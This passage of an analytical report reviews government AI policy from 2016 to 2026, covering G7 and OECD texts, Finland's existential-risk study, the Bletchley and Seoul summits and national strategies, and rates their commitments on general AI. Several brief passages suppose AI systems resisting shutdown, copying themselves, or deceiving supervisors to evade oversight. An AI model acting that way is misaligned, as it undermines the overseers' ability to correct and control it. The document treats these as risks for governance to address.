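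It is unclear how much of Takaichi's proposal the other ministers accepted. Slides by Tsuchiya, an official in her ministry, record that the participating countries agreed to her proposal for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, so Japan had already given up on binding rules. The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016) reported only general support for her call for further discussion. The newspaper's account fits the outcome better, because the G7 (2016) ministers' joint declaration mentioned AI once, in a list of five emerging technologies that also included 5G phone networks, and did not mention her principles.

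The ministers met again in Turin in September 2017. In their annex on "human centric AI", the G7 (2017) ministers cited Japan's draft guidelines as an example of useful discussion, without endorsing them, and looked to the OECD for support. The G7 (2018) innovation ministers issued a statement in Montreal the following March, and in June the leaders adopted the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* at their summit in Quebec. The wording on safety became a little more definite each time:

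| Text | Wording on safety | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu declaration, April 2016 | None for AI, though policies should consider the "broader societal and economic implications" of new technologies | No |
| Turin annex, September 2017 | "Safety" comes last among nine subjects for discussion | No |
| Montreal statement, March 2018 | "Industry-led processes to promote safety and vigilance" | No |
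| Charlevoix vision, June 2018 | "Research and development by industry in safety, assurance, data quality, and data security" | No |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | Systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" | No |

Three of the twelve Charlevoix commitments mention safety, and six mention women or gender equality. The leaders were mainly thinking about who would benefit from AI and whether the public would trust it. They came closest to addressing the problem of control when they promised guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. Such guidance could help a bank manager decide when to overrule loan software, but it would not help if the software hid its mistakes.

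The G7 texts all stay at step 0. They leave safety research mostly to companies, which had little commercial reason to study the control of general AI. The Quebec summit's main communiqué endorsed the AI vision, but Donald Trump withdrew his support for the communiqué within hours of leaving. American officials still went on to help write the OECD's principles.

### The OECD's principles

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference with Japan's communications ministry in October 2017. In May 2018 its digital economy committee agreed to form an expert group, which had more than 50 members from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and once each in Dubai and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its work became the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019),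 which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from it.

Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable misuse "or other adverse conditions". Developers and operators should keep records that allow people to analyse what a system did, and should manage risks continuously at every stage. These duties would apply to a general AI as much as to a simple system such as a spam filter, and a machine that resisted being switched off would surely pose an unreasonable risk. But the ministers did not mention such a machine or say what to do if nobody knew how to make one safe.

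The OECD's definition of an AI system also doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing objectives that are safe to pursue. It covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but a system with human-defined objectives can still be dangerous, like the cleaning robot whose designers reward it for seeing no mess. The OECD described the book it published alongside the principles as a guide to AI "in the present and near term".

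The OECD has since gone further. By July 2023 it had a group on AI futures, and its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reports broad agreement among experts that governments should plan for general AI and reduce its risks "well ahead of its development". This reaches step 3. In May 2024 ministers revised the principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm. In 2017 Japan's advisers had asked developers to consider much the same thing.

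In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, intended as a scientific body and partly modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States was reluctant at first, and the project became the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020 with groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation. It partnered with the OECD in 2024.

### The report that Finland paid for

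Finland's foreign ministry funded the only study from these years of what diplomats could do about human extinction. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) had six authors, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had given evidence to British MPs in 2016. They described superintelligence as a possible existential risk because it could make other dangers worse, for instance by upsetting the balance between rival powers, and could itself be the danger if it arrived before researchers had solved the technical problems of controlling it. They cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom but advised scepticism because of its small sample and possible bias.

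They also explained why governments would tend to neglect such risks. A country that reduces the risk of extinction pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose research on controlling AI costs €10 million and is worth €1 billion to the world. Finland has about 0.07 percent of the world's people, so its share of the benefit would be only about €0.7 million, and a government that considered only that share would not fund the research. Most of the benefit would also go to future generations, who cannot vote.

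The group collected 107 proposals, shortened the list to 17 and then to six, and finally recommended three:

- rules for research on cooling the planet artificially
- international exercises for pandemics caused by engineered germs
- more international attention to existential risk in general

None of the 17 shortlisted proposals was specific to AI, probably because the authors did not know what to ask for. They wrote that few existing governance instruments could apply to risks such as superintelligence, and that the form of any new ones was unclear. A plan to increase research funding, which might have helped with AI, reached the final six but was dropped after a workshop.

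The third recommendation, which would have covered AI indirectly, included a UN General Assembly resolution, training courses for diplomats, representatives for future generations, and perhaps a UN office for reducing existential risk. The paper acknowledged that a weak office might achieve nothing while giving others the impression that somebody was dealing with the problem. It also warned campaigners not to alienate AI researchers, whose help governments would need.

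The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Finnish officials discussed the subject at a full-day workshop with several government agencies in Helsinki, and then in meetings at the president's office and with officials in policy planning and arms control. There is no public sign that Finland later proposed a UN resolution or office on existential risk. Its 2017 national AI programme was about companies, data and skills. The report is at step 3 as advice, and Finland's own policy is at step 0.

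The authors expected diplomacy to be slow. A ban on blinding laser weapons, a much simpler subject, had taken 12 years from the first government proposal to entry into force. Governments made their first joint statement on losing control of AI, a declaration rather than a treaty, eight years after Bostrom's briefing in New York.

### From Bletchley to the US–China dialogue

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both supported, dealt with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments recognised that substantial risks could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for value alignment. The declaration did not mention general AI or superintelligence, but the governments agreed to support research on the safety of frontier models, which is enough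 for step 3 if a general-purpose model counts. Finland was not one of the 28 countries that signed, although the EU did.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement, recognising that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not sign. The summits then moved away from safety. The third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. The fourth, in New Delhi a year later, was the AI Impact Summit.

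The International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, have lasted better. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs them, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. They examine loss of control as one risk among several and describe how much experts disagree about its likelihood. They are the closest thing yet to the regular assessments the EU's expert group recommended in 2018. Their weakness is that they make no policy recommendations, so a government can welcome the findings without changing its policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which does not cover military uses.

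Chinese and US officials have also held direct talks on AI, first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

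The two governments described the dialogue differently. In the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". According to a Reuters report on the summit, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese name as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This difference could decide the agenda. A dialogue on superintelligence with a date for its next meeting would reach step 4, but a dialogue on AI in general could cover only chips and cyberattacks and stay at step 0. The next exchange is due by November 2026.

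## What the strategies committed governments to, and what they left out

In May 2018, Everitt and colleagues wrote that policy on general AI was seldom separable from policy on AI as a whole, and this was true of nearly every national strategy published by the end of that year. Their other claim, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist," slightly overstates the case, because several governments and legislatures had written something about general AI, though they almost never backed it with money or authority.

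### Testing the claim

Everitt and colleagues described existing AI policy as financial incentives plus a preliminary treatment of ethical, legal and social issues. Their main example was the European Union, where EU institutions and their industrial partners had committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics research. The EU had also held two public consultations on liability for robots and included a rule on automated decisions in its new data protection law. None of these measures depended on general AI being possible.

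The description fits France, Germany and South Korea well, but other countries less well. In his December 2018 survey, *Building an AI World*, the Canadian policy researcher Tim Dutton counted 18 national and regional strategies (Dutton, 2018). Only nine had specific policies and funding when governments announced them. The other nine were "guiding documents" that set objectives for later, so even their financial incentives were still to come.

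The claim about general AI also has some exceptions. The US research plan of October 2016 listed four lines of research on keeping self-improving systems safe. Everitt and colleagues mention the Obama administration's moves towards a federal framework but not the paragraph of the plan that lists this research. They add that the Trump administration abandoned the effort in order to concentrate on military spending. That is too strong, since Trump's officials kept the plan and reissued it in 2019. Japan's draft guidelines, the European Parliament's robotics resolution and the American nanotechnology act of 2003 were also exceptions. The act required a federal programme to consider AI beyond human capacity.

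An act of Congress is public policy by any definition. Everitt and colleagues could fairly reply that a clause officials mostly ignored and a paragraph without a budget were policy in form but not in practice.

### Five more strategies

Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Finland and Sweden all had strategies or national programmes by mid-2018. *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) summarises the purpose of each.

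Canada's strategy, part of the 2017 federal budget, provided C$125 million over five years, mainly for researchers and for three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. One of its four goals was "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI. That could have included general AI, but Dutton describes the strategy as primarily about research and talent. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal institute, and Geoffrey Hinton, who advised the Toronto one, later changed the debate when they began to warn publicly about loss of control in 2023. Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024.

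Singapore launched a five-year, S$150 million AI programme in May 2017. It paid for basic research, projects on health, cities and finance, experiments with companies, and nine-month apprenticeships. In June 2018 the government set up an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. Singapore took up long-term safety much later. In 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

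The United Arab Emirates published its strategy in October 2017 and created what Dutton calls the world's first ministry of AI. The main aim was to make government more efficient, with investment in nine sectors from transport to space. The strategy was part of a national plan that runs to 2071, ten years past the date by which machine-learning researchers then saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people. Yet the aims Dutton reports were about cutting costs and diversifying the economy.

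Finland's economic affairs minister appointed a steering group in May 2017 to make the country one of the best at applying AI. Its first interim report made eight recommendations, including a national research centre and the use of AI in public services. The second made another 28, on growth, the labour market, skills and ethics. The foreign ministry was paying for a study of human extinction at the same time, but extinction is not among the subjects of either report.

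Sweden's strategy of May 2018 had no budget and no specific measures. In *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), Sweden's Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation defined AI as intelligence demonstrated by machines, which is broad enough to include general AI. The chapters cover education, research, innovation and use, and infrastructure. The Swedish edition, the Government Offices of Sweden's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*, lists biased or manipulated data, lack of transparency, misuse and hostile use as sources of harm that could lead to discrimination, less trust, economic damage and effects on democracy. Officials wanted Sweden to work on questions that AI was already raising, and these risks were all among them. Sweden has since replaced the document with *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026). In its foreword, ministers promise to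 keep the country and its businesses at the forefront of AI.

### Seventeen documents compared

The table lists these five strategies alongside twelve documents from earlier sections. The last column uses the six-step scale of commitment, from 0 (no mention of general AI) to 5 (a binding rule). Dutton gives the five strategies' aims and budgets but does not say whether their full texts mention general AI, so their cells in that column are marked "unchecked".

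| Document | Year | Type | General AI named? | Time scale | Long-term risk | Action on general AI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report | 2016 | Government report | Yes | At least decades | Loss of control, extinction | Monitor milestones | 3 |
| US research plan | 2016 | Research plan | Yes | Decades | Unsafe self-improvement | Four lines of research | 3 |
| UK Commons report | 2016 | Committee report | Yes | Experts disagree | A warning passed on | None specific | 2 |
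| JASON study | 2017 | Advisory report | Yes | No sign of it yet | Dismissed | Modest research | 3 |
| European Parliament resolution | 2017 | Resolution | Described only | "Long term" | Not specified | Research on long-term risks | 3 |
| China's AI plan | 2017 | National strategy | No | None | "Robot alienation", undefined | None clear | 0 |
| Japan's draft guidelines | 2017 | Advisory guidelines | Covered by definition | None | Loss of control | Testing, supervision, shutdown | 3 |
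| European Commission communication | 2018 | Strategy | No | None | None | None | 0 |
| India's discussion paper | 2018 | Discussion paper | Yes | "If it ever does" | None | None | 1 |
| California's resolution | 2018 | Resolution | Superintelligence | None | Catastrophic risks | Endorses strict controls | 3 |
| Germany's strategy | 2018 | National strategy | As "strong AI" | None | None | None | 1 |
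| EU expert group's draft | 2018 | Advisory guidelines | Yes | Very distant | Unsupervised self-improvement | Regular assessments | 3 |
| Canada | 2017 | National strategy | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None reported | Unrated |
| Singapore | 2017 | National programme | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None reported | Unrated |
| United Arab Emirates | 2017 | National strategy | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None reported | Unrated |
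| Finland | 2017–18 | Task-force reports | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None reported | Unrated |
| Sweden | 2018 | National strategy | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | None reported | Unrated |

The European Parliament's row shows how the rating works. Members described AI that could surpass people but did not use the term "general AI", so the fourth column reads "described only". They also mentioned long-term risks without specifying any. On those columns alone, the document would get a 1 at most. It gets a 3 because members requested research into long-term risks, but not a 4, because the request had no funding, responsible body or deadline.

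Seven of the twelve rated documents reach step 3, but that count overstates how interested governments were. The twelve include many of the documents that discuss general AI most, and none of the seven is a national strategy. Three came from advisers, two were non-binding resolutions passed by legislatures, and two came from American officials who had no new funding to give. The strategies in which governments set their priorities and announced most of their funding are at step 0 or 1, as are those of France and South Korea, and to that extent Everitt and colleagues were right.

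No document in the table goes beyond step 3. The nanotechnology act was at step 4 during these years, but hardly anyone working on AI seems to have noticed it.

### What the surveys of strategies measured

People who compared the strategies at the time did not count long-term safety at all, so their surveys cannot show how rare it was.

Dutton's overview appeared on 28 June 2018 with 15 entries and had 26 by 25 July. He summarized each country's policy and asked readers to point out mistakes and omissions. By his count, 17 governments or regions had released a strategy. He sorted the differences between the strategies into seven themes: research, talent, skills and education, adoption of AI, ethics and inclusion, standards and regulation, and data and infrastructure.

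His December survey, for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), was more systematic. Dutton defined a strategy as a set of coordinated policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its drawbacks. He assessed each strategy as first announced, sorting its contents into eight policy areas and judging how much money and attention each area received. Industrial use was the top priority in eight of the 18 strategies and scientific research in seven. Only five touched on all eight areas. Social inclusion ranked last, just behind the future of work.

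The number of strategies depended heavily on how a strategy was defined. In July, Australia had a budget of A$29.9 million for AI but no strategy yet. In December, it was listed among the fully funded strategies, with less than US$25 million, about the same sum. The European Union moved in the opposite direction, from having a strategy to developing one. CIFAR, which published the survey, also had a stake in the subject because it ran the Canadian strategy that the survey called the first of its kind.

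Two features of Dutton's method matter more for general AI. Its definition of a strategy excluded the United States, which had no coordinated strategy under Trump but whose officials had written the most about general AI. The survey also had no separate category for research on controlling advanced AI, so a government that spent 100 million on AI research and reserved 20 million of it for ways to shut down a general system would get the same shade on Dutton's chart as one that spent the same total and reserved nothing for that purpose.

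In February 2019 Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Toward AI Security*. It examined the robustness of AI from a cybersecurity standpoint, according to Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. She analysed the policies of ten countries and drew on data from 27. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, reported that only half of the strategies discussed the need for AI that could withstand cyberattacks, and only two mentioned online disinformation and manipulation. MeriTalk's account includes no finding on general AI. Her framework was still closer to the subject than Dutton's, because a government that has not considered cyberattacks is unlikely to have considered AI that resists its operators.

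Later surveys covered more countries under similar headings. DataGovHub's *G20 AI Strategies* (2019) compared funding, research, infrastructure, ethics, jobs, standards and data governance. By January 2020 the world's 15 largest economies all had a strategy or were preparing one, according to the second edition of CIFAR's *Building an AI World* (2020). The OECD's *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) covered research, industrial uses, skills, the labour market, regulation and international cooperation. Because these categories follow what governments had chosen to write about, the surveys are a good record of what the strategies contain but are little help in finding what they left out.

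### Five gaps

Comparing the strategies with what people worried about advanced AI wanted helps to show the gaps. The fullest statement of those concerns from these years is *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who led a centre on the subject within Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push over the next 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion and perhaps AI research. He saw the governance problem as being ready for that moment.

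*A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks* offers a more practical list of steps a ministry could take, adapted from best practice in nuclear safety. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power.) The notes were written in Britain in 2019 and published in 2022. They are an unpolished draft, and the author had changed some of these views by the time of publication.

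No government committed money to research on controlling general AI, although it would have cost very little. The notes put the annual budget of Britain's research councils at £3 billion and estimated that 0.1 percent of it, £3 million, could fund all the world's existing technical research on AI safety. France had just promised €1.5 billion for AI as a whole. By 2022 the author was less keen on publicly funding safety research, fearing that the money would make AI more capable instead of safer.

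Nor did any government give an official the job of watching for general AI. The White House had suggested a subcommittee, and the EU's experts recommended assessments without saying who should make them. The notes proposed a more ordinary route through Britain's National Risk Register. Officials list civil emergencies that have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, and each goes to a minister who must prepare for it. Suppose an official in 2019 thought there was one chance in 100 that general AI would arrive within five years, and one in 100 that it would then cause a disaster. The combined chance is

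0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,

which is twice the threshold. An official therefore had to be very sceptical indeed to leave general AI off the list on grounds of probability. The more respectable ground was that nobody could defend either number.

Companies had no duties specific to general AI. American officials had asked them to share news of their progress, and Japan's advisers had asked them to pay attention to control. The notes called for a regulator like the one for British nuclear power, staffed by technical experts and with broad goals instead of detailed rules. Everitt and colleagues cite a proposal by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for a global regulatory body. They also cite Seth Baum's objection that rules imposed from outside can lead researchers to look for ways around them. Baum preferred to make researchers want to build safe AI, for instance through social norms and public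 commitments.

Emergency plans were missing altogether. If Dafoe's imaginary laboratory had telephoned its government in 2018, no published plan said who should take the call. The notes recommended "defence in depth", in which several independent safeguards protect a system, and suggested that officials consider manual shut-offs for the internet or electricity. They gave the example of an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, five of six safety devices failed. If each device had failed independently one time in ten, the chance of exactly five failures would have been

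6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 18,500.

Either the devices were much worse than that or, more probably, one accident disabled several of them at once. Safeguards against a general AI could also fail together, because a machine able to deceive one human supervisor might well deceive the next.

Governments had no international agreement on general AI either. Dafoe ranked the possible solutions from informal norms through non-binding agreements and treaties to permanent institutions, and asked how outsiders might verify compliance. The G7 and OECD texts belong near the informal end of his range, and they did not cover general AI. Everitt and colleagues report a finding by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that one form of cooperation, sharing information between teams building general AI, can make a dangerous race worse.

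However, governments had no finished programme to adopt. Dafoe's agenda consists mostly of questions for researchers, and he complained that scholars had paid the subject negligible attention even as leaders asked for guidance. Ministers in 2018 would have had far fewer specific proposals to choose from than the later review *Advanced AI Governance* lists. Those include licences for developers, temporary or permanent pauses, and controls on inputs to AI such as computing power.

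### Talk of a race

One explanation for the gaps is that governments thought they were in a race. The most quoted evidence is Vladimir Putin's remark to Russian students in September 2017 that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". Everitt and colleagues treated it as typical of growing rhetoric about an AI arms race. Dutton opened his overview by announcing that the race to lead the world in AI had officially begun.

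Putin also spoke of "threats that are difficult to predict", in a passage that the British notes use as their epigraph. He told the students that a monopoly would be undesirable, and that if Russia took the lead, "we will share this know-how with the entire world". Dutton doubted the promise but thought the words left out of the quotation were important, because he took "if" to mean that Russia was behind. He cited an estimate that Russia invested about $12.5 million a year in AI.

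The promise to share also bears on technology races, which Dafoe defined by their large gains from relative advantage. Those gains tempt each side to sacrifice other things, including safety, to get ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries are building general AI. A careful project has a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and a hasty one has a 25 percent chance. A hasty project always finishes before a careful one. If both projects are careful or both are hasty, each country is equally likely to finish first. Success is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the other country.

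| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 57, B gets 57 | A gets 15, B gets 75 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 75, B gets 15 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

A expects more from haste whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and expect 45, although each would expect 57 if both took care. If the winner shares so much that coming second is worth 70, two careful countries each expect about 81. One that switched to haste would expect only 75, so neither has a reason to switch, though each would still hurry if it expected the other to. A believable promise to share would have been a safety measure, but hardly anyone outside Russia repeated Putin's promise, and few would have believed it.

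Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that even talk of a race could raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners. *Killer Apps*, published in 2019 by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the idea of an AI arms race was based on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

Ordinary industrial competition fits the evidence on why governments neglected general AI better than race rhetoric does. Finland wanted to be among the best at applying AI, Germany wanted a mark of quality for its exports, and research or industry came first in 15 of the 18 strategies in Dutton's survey. Officials who wanted factories and hospitals to adopt AI within five years had little reason to write about machines that might arrive in forty. Race rhetoric does not explain much, because Dutton also reports no action on general AI from Sweden, Finland and Canada,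 which were not competing to rule the world. The Obama White House cared a great deal about American leadership, yet it discussed general AI at some length. According to MeriTalk, Cussins Newman found that the United States and China shared many priorities, including reliable systems and international collaboration.

### Present harms and the fear of seeming alarmist

Another explanation is that urgent problems crowded out distant ones. Officials faced real cases of biased software and opaque decisions, with victims who could complain. The House of Lords committee's report of April 2018 is some evidence for this. According to the British notes, the committee endorsed testimony from Cambridge's existential-risk centre on cybersecurity, technology with both civilian and military uses, and a possible arms race, but did not recognise the risks of superintelligence.

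The surveys suggest that attention to present harms is also an incomplete explanation for the neglect of long-term risk, because the strategies did not cover present harms well either. Inclusion was the lowest priority in Dutton's survey, and Cussins Newman found only two strategies that mentioned disinformation. Governments seem to have put growth ahead of both kinds of risk. The documents that treated long-term risk most seriously, such as the White House report and the EU expert group's draft, also said a lot about bias and accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to one subject displaces the other.

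Embarrassment was probably part of the reason the strategies left out general AI. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides by Dafoe for a machine-learning audience, began with the "common misunderstanding" that anyone who pays attention to a technology's risks must think them probable, or the technology bad overall. Dafoe presumably started there because he had met the reaction often. JASON called the fear of general AI uninformed, a White House official joked about "imaginary beasts", and members of the European Parliament removed the sentence about the survival of the species. But no official is on record as having left general AI out of a strategy for fear of ridicule, so the size of the effect is a guess.

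Dafoe explained this by incentives, as did the study that Finland's foreign ministry funded. His list of catastrophic risks suggests a further reason. Besides machines with the wrong goals, it includes totalitarian rule supported by AI, war between great powers, and competition that slowly wears away what people value. Governments themselves would be the danger in the cases of totalitarian rule and war, and few governments commission strategies to guard against their own actions.

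### Was the neglect reasonable?

There is a good case that leaving general AI out was reasonable. Most researchers expected it to be decades away, and they disagreed about whether it would be dangerous. The British notes, written in 2019 by someone worried about the risk, still said it was not clear that a government would be sensible to recognise it officially while experts were so divided. Premature rules could have targeted the wrong technology. Work on nearer problems also partly prepared for later ones. Dafoe described many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of the transformative ones, and Everitt and colleagues noted that solutions to safety problems often have more immediate benefits too.

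Governments can also move fast when they have to. Dafoe recalls that American intelligence officials knew about the Soviet satellite programme before Sputnik, and that Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. But within months, public alarm had redirected American technology policy and led to the creation of what is now DARPA. Britain responded about as quickly to ChatGPT in 2023.

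It was uncertain when AGI would arrive. Dafoe, using a survey of AI researchers, put the chance of AI that outperformed people at every task at about 10 percent within a decade and 25 percent within two. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. They can be wrong in either direction. Even the people building a technology may not foresee how soon it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Progress can also be slower than expected. About ten years passed between the discovery of penicillin and a major funder's recognition that it deserved serious money.

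The lack of consensus was partly a result of the neglect. Officials would not pay for research because experts disagreed, and the experts had few studies to settle the disagreement. The notes included requests for academics to build or demonstrate a consensus and for the government to fund better estimates of the risk. Funding those estimates would have been the quicker way to find out whether a consensus was possible. According to MeriTalk, Cussins Newman warned that waiting would also make international coordination harder, as countries became committed to their own technologies and institutions.

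These replies justify some of the gaps, but not all of them. A licensing law for general AI in 2018 would have needed a legal definition of something nobody had built, and the American bill that attempted a definition called it a "notional future" system. Emergency powers over the internet would have been hard to defend when JASON had just dismissed the danger. But a small research budget and one official to report on progress each year would have cost a few million pounds, restricted nobody, and been useful even if general AI never came.

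By 2022 the notes' author had settled on a more modest goal than official recognition. Governments did not need to mention extinction, but the rules they were writing for current systems should still work if AI became far more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt had given British MPs almost the same advice in 2016. Following it would have required only some extra thought about documents governments were already writing.
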